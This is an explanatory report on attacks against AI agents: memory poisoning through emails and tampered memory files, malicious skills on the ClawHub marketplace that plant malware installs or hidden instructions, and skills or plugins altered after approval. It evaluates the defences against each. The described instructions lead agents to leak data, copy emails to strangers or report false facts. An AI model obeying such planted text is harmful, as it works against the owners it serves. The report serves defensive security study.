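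In an attack that Cisco devised against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user asks the agent to set up a project and approves the installation of a software package the project needs. A script in the package then overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of such a file into the system prompt. With its memory altered, the agent recommended storing a secret key directly in shared source code and gave no warning. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, calls the attack MemoryTrap.

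In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting memories into the system prompt, which gives them less authority. It also told Cisco that it treats the computer's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Checking what the agent writes to memory would not have helped here, because the script changed the files directly.

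Most of these fixes limit what a false note can do after it is in memory. They do much less to keep it out.

### How often a single email is enough

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that a single email planted a lasting false memory in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 percent on Claude Code's developer kit with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

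Other tests produced lower figures. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the hostile content in 34 percent of cases and Hermes in 67 percent. Once saved, the content influenced a related request in a later session 17 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 65 percent in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of very roughly 6 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes.

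Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and it condenses its memory once the text reaches 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text reaches easily. It also puts the saved memory into the system prompt of every new session. According to the paper, the OpenClaw version tested brought back a note only if the agent searched for it. The gap was widest for plain false statements that contained no instructions, which OpenClaw saved 8 percent of the time and Hermes 65 percent. The test was somewhat artificial, because the agent received emails and web pages as labelled blocks of text and not through its real tools.

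Gadgil and colleagues had little success in their early attempts to plant text through outside content. They suspect that Claude Code and Codex treat memory files as more privileged than other files. They did not pursue the question, so their result is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Screening by content

An obvious defence is to scan each note before storing it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, using a standard set of questions about long chat histories. For 120 of the questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in an ordinary tone. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchange gives the number as 15.

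These 360 exchanges made up 1.2 percent of the stored material but cut the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent. Aegis's screening rejected none of them, although it caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in a separate test. Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would hardly do better, because it would have to know how many playlists the user has, and a scanner that already knew this would make the memory unnecessary.

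Detectors built for prompt injection do better when the text contains an instruction. The best of the four tested in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* caught 84 percent of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, and 43 percent of those without. It raised a false alarm on only 1 percent of harmless inputs. Such a detector is probably worth having, but it would miss the printer's new account number.

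### Approving each write

The harness can show the owner each new note and ask for approval before saving it, as Rehberger recommends for Gemini. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this that blocked nearly every change, good or bad, but no owner answered the approval requests in their test.

Approval by a real owner should work well against the marketing buttons, because someone who has just asked for a summary would be surprised by a request to trust the site forever. It would work less well against the email about the printer's account, because the note looks like something the assistant ought to remember. An owner who gets ten such requests a day will also probably stop reading them.

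A stricter rule about what deserves saving would reduce the number of requests. The instructions for writing memory in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, include such a rule. Except for records of events, a note must contain something the user directly stated or confirmed, describe the right subject, be likely to matter in later sessions, and be hard to look up elsewhere. Judging by the gap between OpenClaw and Hermes, narrower rules reduce poisoning, but the assistant also learns less. For example, the studio's assistant could no longer save a change of delivery address from an email unless the owner mentioned it.

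Even this rule doesn't stop the marketing buttons, because their text arrives in the user's input box and so looks to the assistant like something the user directly stated.

### Labelling each note with its origin

A label can restore information about a note's source that is lost when the note is written. In the system that Zhan and colleagues tested, a model identifies the message that a note is mainly based on, and the harness labels the note according to who sent that message. A claim from the user counts as authorised. A claim from a tool, which would include an email, counts as unendorsed, so the agent may mention it but may not base a protected action on it without the user's approval.

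Zhan and colleagues first gave seven models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. The table shows the average percentage of the time that the seven models took the action.

| What came with the claim | The user had never endorsed it | The user had stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The source, mentioned in the note's wording | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
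| A correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| A correct label and the source in the wording | 2.7 | 53.9 |

When nothing indicated a claim's source, the models acted on endorsed and unendorsed claims equally often. The general warning was a poor solution because it made them more cautious about both. The label made them act selectively, although the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, still acted on a third of the unendorsed claims when given only the label.

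These labels were correct by design. In a full run, where the system had to write the memories and work out the labels itself, unauthorised actions fell from 59 to 0 in 350 cases. The number of legitimate tasks completed went from 139 to 140. That is only 40 percent of the legitimate tasks, largely because the system had often failed to save the relevant fact, which labelling can't fix.

An attacker who can't change a label may still try to get a false one assigned. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes how a false claim can enter through the agent's own summary of a web page. A trusted tool can also repeat the claim, as would happen if the assistant put the new account number in the calendar and later read it back. Or the attacker can fake corroboration, for instance by sending the same claim from several addresses. The paper proposes having a trusted part of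 the system record the true origin, and permanently tying the note's authority to that record. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly relies on the platform's own records and ignores how the summary is worded.

*MemLineage* (2026) goes further by signing each note cryptographically and recording which earlier notes it came from, so a summary of a summary of an email still counts as coming from the email. This adds less than a millisecond per operation. However, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that *MemLineage* never lets legitimate information from an untrusted source lead to an action. A real change to the printer's account is an example of such information.

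Labels can also do damage if the harness uses them to decide which notes the model gets to see. Aegis ranks notes by a weighted sum. Leaving out some minor terms, it is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust)

The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7 and outside material has 0. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a genuine note scores 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 more than a false one for trust. The false note still ranks higher if its similarity value is more than 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 above the genuine note's. In Karunanidhi's test, the false notes resembled the expected questions so closely that this difference was 0.32. The ranking therefore raised accuracy only from 30 percent to 31.7 percent.

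Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the similarity lead that a false note needs to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 47.5 percent. But in another test, which had no attack and where the correct answers came from outside material, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 percent because the system no longer retrieved any notes that contained an answer. The studio's assistant would likewise fail to retrieve any price, deadline or address that arrived by email.

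Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but has not built such a limit. The results of Zhan and colleagues point to another defence, which is to let the model see the note but restrict what it may do because of it. That protects the studio's payments, but would not necessarily stop the assistant from repeating a false fact in conversation.

Neither approach currently handles the marketing buttons. Labeling text by the channel it arrives through would record the user as the source of the planted text, which would give it the highest authority a note can have. To prevent this, the harness would have to treat text from a link as outside material until the user edits or confirms it.

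### Keeping separate stores

A harness can keep outside claims in a separate store instead of labelling them in a common one. *ZoneClaw*, in which a gatekeeper decides what moves into trusted memory, stopped nearly all attacks in its four test scenarios. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which outside material becomes a "candidate" memory and the harness, not the model, decides whether to promote it. A promoted memory must have a fixed structure and carries little authority.

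A fixed structure leaves little room for hidden instructions. A field for the printer's name can hold a name, and a field for the rent's due date can hold a date. But many useful notes don't fit into fields. The studio's assistant might have nowhere to record that the printer gets slow before Christmas and that the owner likes to order early. This loss of expressiveness is a deliberate trade-off in the paper's design.

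### Expiry, review and rollback

Some false notes will get through, so it also matters how long they last and how easily the owner can remove them.

With expiry, the harness deletes notes after a set time or ranks them lower as they age. This shortens the period in which a planted note can do harm, but there is little evidence of how much it helps on its own. It probably helps against a planted recommendation meant to influence the assistant months later, but not against a false account number that the assistant uses within days. An attacker can also replace an expired note by sending another email. Expiry removes true notes too, unless the owner reconfirms them periodically.

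Vendors and researchers most often recommend user review as a defence. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Copilot shows saved memories in its settings, and Gemini has a page for them. Reviewing them takes time, and Microsoft doubts that most people would notice a problem or know how to check for one. Users should be able to spot a note that praises an unfamiliar company, but they are less likely to notice a wrong digit in an account number, or 15 playlists instead of 20.

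Companies can also use queries published by Microsoft to search their records for links that lead to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The results show who may have clicked such a link, but only a log of memory writes would show which users' assistants had their memory changed.

Rollback means restoring the memory to an earlier state. Karunanidhi did this exactly after each attack, using identifiers recorded when each false entry was added. A real victim has no record of which entries are false. The studio's owner could restore last month's copy of the memory file, but would lose every genuine note made since.

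Deleting only the false note may not be enough either, since the agent may have used it to write other material. The account number could be in a summary of the month's work, or in the invoice skill if the agent updates its own skills. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) lists cleaning up such derived material among the protections that nobody has yet certified for long-running agents. A record of which notes were derived from which, like the one in *MemLineage*, would at least show where to look. The harness has to keep this record from the beginning, though, because the agent will have lost track of the sources by the time the owner discovers the false note.

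## Malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace

To poison an agent's memory, an attacker needs the agent to read hostile text, save it and act on it later. The publisher of a malicious skill can skip the first two steps because the agent's owner installs the text, believing it to be a useful tool. In early 2026, attackers published malicious skills on a large scale at ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

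### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder built around a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. The studio's invoice skill might tell the agent to search for emails with a PDF attached, run a script that finds the amount in each one, and then request the payments. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues took a snapshot of 67,453 public skills on ClawHub on 31 May 2026 and found that only about 10 percent included code files.

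According to Snyk, a company that sells code-security tools, publishing a skill used to require only a `SKILL.md` file and a week-old GitHub account. Nobody reviewed the skill, and it didn't need a digital signature.

A phone app normally runs in its own compartment and needs permission to use the camera or contacts, but an OpenClaw skill has no such compartment by default. Its instructions can lead the model to request any tool the agent has, and its scripts run with the agent's access to files and the network. The studio's invoice skill needs to read invoices and request payments, but it could also read the owner's private email, copy the payment token or write to the memory file.

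### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics and apparently belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent called Alex narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

The campaign used fake installation requirements to get users to install malware. An owner looking for a tool to summarise YouTube videos, for example, would find a skill with professional-looking documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program, which was the malware. To install it, Windows users had to download and run a file, and Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal, the Mac's command-line window.

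On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies system and browser passwords, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, chat logs, and the keys developers use to log in to other computers. The Windows malware could record keystrokes.

Koi sorted the skills by disguise. The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 57 posed as YouTube tools, and 29 used misspellings or variants of the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool to catch people who mistyped it.

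Ordinary antivirus software had trouble finding the malware because it was never in the skill itself. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake Yahoo Finance skill that led to the same malware. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, and none of them flagged the skill, because the package contained almost no code. The ClawHub account that published it had also published at least 313 other malicious skills.

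Either the agent or its owner could carry out the fake installation step. A well-trained model might refuse to download and run an unknown program, just as Claude Opus 4.6 rarely followed hostile text in a skill when Wang and colleagues tested it. But a better model would not help if the owner pastes the command into the Terminal, because the model is not involved in that step.

Six of the malicious skills were not part of the campaign. Three used a different fake program. Two were working tools for a prediction market, with one added line of code that gave the attacker control of the computer when the owner ran a normal search. The sixth posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address. In the last three, the malicious code was in a script, which the model does not have to read.

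### Why the counts differ

Researchers have since made many counts of malicious skills, with very different totals. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) covers several marketplaces. The antivirus company ESET scanned a much larger collection in the first half of the year, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gave figures for skills submitted to the company's own service.

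| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | Early in the year | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET | March | 60,000 | About 600 | About 1% |
| ESET | May | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

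Part of the difference comes from the growth of ESET's collection. Between March and May, the collection grew fifteenfold while the number of malicious skills in it grew about fivefold, so the malicious share fell.

The figure from Koc and colleagues is low partly because ClawHub had already removed or blocked the skills from the early campaigns. It also relies on ClawHub's own automated verdicts, and Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are. VirusTotal's sample probably contains too high a share of malicious skills, since people tend to submit files to a malware-checking service when they suspect them.

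A single persistent attacker can also greatly change the share of malicious skills. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2 percent, which is close to the figures from May. Koi's figure of 11.9 percent mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded in the marketplace's first weeks.

Even counts from the same weeks disagree. In early February, the security company Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17 percent, while Koi put it at 12 percent. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis more recently counted more than 575 OpenClaw skills that delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners or data-stealing programs. Koi had found more by mid-February, but Acronis was describing only one kind of skill.

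All these figures are counts of skills, not victims. Most come from companies that sell protection against malicious software and so have some reason to define "malicious" broadly.

### Careless skills

The number of malicious skills reported depends most on how "malicious" is defined. In February, VirusTotal distinguished skills that steal data or install malware on purpose from the many that are merely badly written. A badly written skill might store a password in its code, ask for more access than it needs or run commands unsafely. It can still cost its owner money if someone exploits it, but its author did not intend this, and a corrected version would solve the problem.

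The reported size of the problem depends heavily on what is counted. Snyk's study confirmed 76 malicious payloads, but 13.4 percent of the skills, or more than 500, had at least one critical security issue.

ClawHub uses three verdicts: clean, suspicious and malicious. In the May snapshot, 61.9 percent of skills were clean and 37.8 percent were suspicious. "Suspicious" means that the skill deserves a closer look before anyone trusts it. For example, one suspicious skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku televisions. It works as advertised, but it can also take commands through Telegram, which its documentation does not properly disclose.

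Even the malicious verdict covers different kinds of harm. One skill received it for openly offering to get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots. This could harm the websites, but not necessarily the person who installs the skill.

Access to private data is a poor way to tell clean skills from suspicious ones. NVIDIA's scanner warned about data leaving the computer for 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones. A skill that emails its owner a daily summary and a skill that steals data both have to send data somewhere. A reviewer has to compare what a skill does with what it claims to do to tell the difference.

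### ClawHub's screening

OpenClaw responded within days of the first reports. In February, it began sending skills to VirusTotal (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into a single file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the whole package, and a version of Google's Gemini model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what the skill would actually do.

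ClawHub automatically approves skills that scan as benign, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a clean one has changed.

OpenClaw warned from the start that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language won't match any virus signature.

ClawHub later added its own review, ClawScan. For almost every skill in the May snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the final decision, using information about the skill's origin and the results of three scanners. One scanner applies fixed rules to the code and text. VirusTotal supplies antivirus results, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to look for risky powers and misleading descriptions. ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June.

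Koc and colleagues found that these scanners rarely flag the same skills. The rules flagged 6.6 percent of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7 percent and SkillSpector 48.7 percent. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82 percent were flagged by only one. The researchers, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that each scanner detects a different kind of risk and that no marketplace should rely on just one.

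This is probably right, but their contrast between SkillSpector and VirusTotal is weaker than it looks. SkillSpector flagged only 6.8 percent of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent. But 192 of those skills had no SkillSpector result at all, and SkillSpector flagged the other 14, so its low figure doesn't show that it misses malware. VirusTotal's high figure is also hard to interpret, because its results were among the evidence for the verdict.

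Fifty of the 206 malicious skills had not been flagged by any of the scanners. ClawScan classified them as malicious based on other evidence, such as where they came from.

### What got through

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that this screening had missed. Between February and May 2026, it found five that anyone could still download (Unit 42, 2026).

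Two of the malicious skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered password-stealing malware for Macs. They used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc. One had passed the automated audit and the other had no verdict yet. The audit's failure is surprising because more than 300 known skills had followed that pattern and Koi had described it in detail three months earlier.

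A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that the early campaigns had also used. Another security company, JFrog, had reported this skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The last two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, was advertised as an adviser on banks and brokers. It fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to always use the publisher's referral links, which earn a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents, and outside buyers might mistake the agents' activity for real demand.

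OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The finding proves that the screening had gaps but not how large they were, because Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined or how many the screening had correctly blocked.

VirusTotal's October figures help explain why the gaps exist. Of the 6,637 malicious skills it identified, 62 percent contained harmful instructions in ordinary language but no malicious code. One skill for writing sales emails contained an instruction to blind-copy every message to an outside address. Another, for looking up health statistics, contained an instruction to always report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero.

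Such instructions are usually visible to anyone who opens the file, although attackers may word them to look routine. VirusTotal found deliberate hiding in only 1.4 percent of the malicious skills, and describes that figure as a lower bound. Reading a skill before installing it is therefore useful, at least for someone who knows what to look for. The owner of a design studio, for example, may well not know whether an invoice skill has a good reason to contact an unfamiliar address.

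### Rules, model review and test runs

A marketplace can check a skill in three main ways. It can use a rule-based scanner to search the files for known malicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It can have a language model read the skill and judge whether it is malicious. Or it can install the skill in a sandbox, a closed-off test computer, and watch what the skill does.

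Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, built a system of the third kind, called SkillDetonate. An agent uses the skill in the sandbox as an ordinary owner's agent would. If the agent or a script tries to open a sensitive file, such as a password file, the system supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents and tracks it, even through programs that compress or encrypt it.

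The verdict depends on two rules. The first prohibits sending marked data to any outside address that is not on an approved list. The second prohibits writing outside approved folders and installing or running programs from untrusted sources. If the studio's invoice skill read the payment token and sent it to a stranger's server, it would break the first rule, no matter what was written in its instructions. Tracking the data also prevents many false alarms. When Ji and colleagues turned tracking off, the share of harmless skills flagged rose from 2 to 16 percent, because many such skills open sensitive files and use the network.

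They compared the three methods on attacks built for a benchmark and on 622 real malicious skills. The table gives results for the skills in their original form.

| Method | Constructed attacks caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scanner (Cisco) | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Review by a language model | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
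| Test run (SkillDetonate) | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |

The rule-based scanner did best on the real skills, probably because so many of them come from a few campaigns that repeat the same tricks. It did much worse on the constructed attacks. The language model in this test was a DeepSeek model asked only whether the skill was malicious, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger model with better instructions, such as the one behind ClawScan, would do.

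Ji and colleagues also disguised malicious skills without changing the skills' behavior, and the disguised versions got past most of the scanners they tested more than 80 percent of the time. The disguises hardly changed SkillDetonate's results. Averaged over original and disguised versions, it caught 97 percent of the constructed attacks and 87 percent of the real ones, and it wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless skills.

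In most of the real attacks that the detector missed, the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no bad behaviour to detect. A more cautious model in the sandbox could therefore make the detector worse, because a skill might pass the test and then harm an owner whose agent is less cautious. Ji and colleagues propose an agent that carries out every instruction it reads. Other missed attacks failed because they needed an account or a server that was no longer running, and a few took longer than the 15-minute limit.

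The 87 percent also leaves out 81 real skills that could not run properly in the Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of these, its detection rate would have been about 77 percent. Many real attacks target Macs and Windows computers, so a marketplace would need sandboxes for those too.

Some harmful skills would probably pass any test of this kind. Money-radar and the skill with the false malaria figures only change the advice the owner gets, without stealing files or installing programs. To catch them, a person or a model has to read their text and recognize that it works against the owner.

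Testing all 67,453 skills in the May snapshot, at 153 seconds each, would take one sandbox about 119 days, or 100 sandboxes a little over a day. Repeating this daily would be expensive, but testing each new version once seems feasible. Ji and colleagues recommend test runs as the main defence, with rule-based scanning as a cheap first filter.

### How much a flag tells the marketplace

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that it catches 87 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, as SkillDetonate did. If *p* is the share of all skills that are malicious, then

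share of flagged skills that are malicious = 0.87*p* ÷ (0.87*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The table works this out for a marketplace of 10,000 skills.

| Malicious share of all skills | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 26 | 199 | 12% |
| 1% | 87 | 198 | 31% |
| 12% | 1,044 | 176 | 86% |

The detector's error rates are the same in all three rows. If 12 percent of skills are malicious, roughly the share Koi found in early February, a marketplace could reasonably block every flagged skill. At 1 percent, doing so would block more than two harmless skills for each malicious one, and at 0.3 percent, the share in the May snapshot, nearly eight.

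The result is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, which is the least certain of these numbers. SkillDetonate's 2 percent comes from 3 alarms in 150 tests on harmless benchmark skills, and these were only 50 different skills in three versions each. The true rate could plausibly be 0.5 percent or 6 percent. If 1 percent of skills are malicious, 64 percent of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 13 percent at the higher rate. Real marketplace skills could well cause more false alarms than benchmark skills, because many have legitimate reasons to handle private data.

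So when few skills are malicious, sending flagged skills to a human reviewer makes more sense than blocking them automatically. If 1 percent are malicious, the reviewer would have 285 skills to check out of 10,000. ClawHub's suspicious label, by contrast, applied to more than a third of the marketplace. Owners who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

A clean result is also useful. In the same example, 13 of the 9,715 skills that the detector did not flag are malicious, so choosing an unflagged skill at random lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 750.

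A marketplace can make its flags more reliable by testing only skills that already look suspicious, since a larger share of those will be malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that a first check had found suspicious. This approach misses any malicious skill that passes the first check. *Beyond Maliciousness* instead chose skills for its own test runs without using earlier risk signals.

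Information about the publisher also helps. All 314 skills that VirusTotal analysed from one account were malicious, so after confirming the first few, ClawHub would have had good reason to suspect the rest. But an attacker can open another account, and digital signatures may not prevent this. Acronis also describes a campaign involving ordinary desktop programs, in which attackers obtained valid signing certificates through shell companies and replaced each revoked certificate with one obtained through another company.

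## Extensions that changed after they were approved

A marketplace checks a skill at one point in time, but agents may keep using it for months. If someone changes the skill after the check, the result is out of date. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem.

Suppose the owner of the design studio reads the whole invoice skill before installing it and finds nothing wrong. The publisher, or a thief who takes over the publisher's account, could still release a harmful new version. That would change the skill's files, so a program that compares files could detect it. But the skill may also link to a web page or get some of its tools from an MCP server, a service that offers tools to agents through a common interface. Whoever runs the page or the server can change it without changing any file on the studio's computer.

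ClawHub rescans its skills daily, which can catch some changes made after approval. However, an agent can load a changed file before the next scan, and scanning a skill's files doesn't cover outside pages that the skill links to.

### An email tool with an extra recipient

An early case was postmark-mcp, an MCP server that ran on the user's computer and let an agent send email through the Postmark service. A developer with no connection to Postmark published it on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages, and the early versions worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, which reported the change, put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week.

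If the studio's assistant had used this package, the model would have requested an email to one client, and the package would then have added the second recipient. The model would have received only confirmation that the email had been sent. As with the hostile scripts that Wang and colleagues tested, a better-trained model would not have helped, and neither would a careful review of an earlier version of the package.

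### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In the summer of 2026, an attacker did something similar on skills.sh, a public catalogue of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day.

On 2 July, the attacker copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and put the copy online under a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the real ones, and one showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led an agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The skills were eighth on the site's trending list that day.

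The program collected passwords, keys and other credentials. On a Mac or Linux computer, it looked in 127 places, including the files where developers keep their logins for cloud services. The program was stored outside the skill, so the attacker could replace it at any time without editing the skill again.

By the time Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, their install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. The number of people who installed them is unclear because the total combines several skills from one repository that referred to each other, and the site counts repeated installs separately. Some of the skills had counters near 300,000, so users or automated systems may often have installed the whole set together. Nobody knows how many agents ran the hostile instructions.

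Most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the skills turned hostile, since the six skills on the trending list showed only 46,600 installs that day. The clean week gave the skills a listing and some reputation, and then nobody stopped them for three weeks.

The same attacker also uploaded two packages containing similar malware to PyPI, the public catalogue for the Python programming language, on 13 and 20 July. Outside researchers detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has years of experience with malicious packages and many people scanning it, so a skill catalogue could presumably detect malware in much less than three weeks.

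Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the story, but others can check much of its account. Archived copies of skills.sh show the trending list, and public malware databases record the two Python packages. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

### A clean skill with a changing link

The Hacker News (2026) describes a test that the security company AIR ran in June, in which the skill itself didn't need to change. AIR wrote a skill presented as a way to build landing pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. It got the skill accepted into a collection that about 36,000 people had starred on GitHub, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

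The skill linked to a page that AIR controlled for its setup instructions. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, examined the skill's files and marked it safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

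AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that figure, and AIR published it when it was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills. In its September funding announcement, AIR (2026) reports, again by its own count, that more than 17,800 public extensions, with 6.7 million installations, relied on outside instructions from untrusted sources. Many of those extensions may only link to a manual.

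The method has better support than the numbers. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, the firm concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting one until it passes. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) presents catalogues whose owners control where skills come from and who may approve them as more promising. A company could run such a catalogue for its staff, but it would need someone to approve the skills.

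### Hashes, pins and signatures

Software developers have long had ways to detect a changed file, and all of them start with a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file. ClawHub also uses hashes to look up skills at VirusTotal.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, normally uses hashes of 40 characters with 16 possible values each, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ (16⁴⁰) of them. The same content always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can write a harmful skill that matches the hash of an existing harmless one.

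A pin uses the hash to hold an extension at one version:

1. A reviewer reads one snapshot of the invoice skill and approves it.
2. The marketplace records that snapshot's hash in its catalogue.
3. The harness requests the snapshot with that hash and downloads it.
4. The harness works out the hash of what it received, compares it with the catalogue, and stops if the two differ.

Pinning an extension to a hash ensures that the user gets the approved code only if the hash of the downloaded code is compared with the pinned one. A pin can also name a version number instead of a hash. This is weaker because the publisher chooses the number, so the pin is reliable only if the catalogue prevents version numbers from being reused. npm does prevent this, so a user of postmark-mcp who had pinned the version before 1.0.16 would have kept the harmless code.

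A signature also shows who approved the files. The publisher keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. The publisher's computer hashes the skill and signs the hash with the private key. The harness then hashes the copy it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If somebody takes over the repository and changes the skill but doesn't have the private key, the check fails.

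| Check | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the same files that produced the recorded hash | Who wrote them and whether they are safe |
| Pin to a hash | The agent has the version that the reviewer approved | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed these exact files | Whether that person is honest, or stole the key |

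Signatures make updating easier than pins do, but they also let harmful updates through more easily. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as any earlier version.

None of these checks would have stopped AIR's test. The files never changed, so the hash still matched. It covered the text of the link but not the linked page. An honest skill's publisher can avoid this problem by copying the instructions into the package, where a pin does cover them. A harness could also store a hash of the linked page, but then the skill would stop working whenever someone fixed a typo there. Hashes can't help with search results, exchange rates or new email, because the agent fetches these to get new information.

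MCP servers that run on somebody else's computer have the same problem. As Red Hat Developer (2026) points out, the operator can change what such a server returns without changing any code in the user's repository, so no review takes place. Pinning the server's address only ensures that the agent contacts the same server.

### Four agents that skipped the comparison

In Plugin4Shell, which AIR published on 17 September, plugins were pinned but the comparison was not made. It affected four widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The plugins these agents install can combine skills, scripts and connections to MCP servers.

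According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that developers can give a Git branch, a separate line of work, a name that looks exactly like a snapshot's hash. If a branch and a snapshot both match the request, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore have other code installed in place of the reviewed code, and the pin would still look correct. Gemini CLI requested the code differently but had the same gap.

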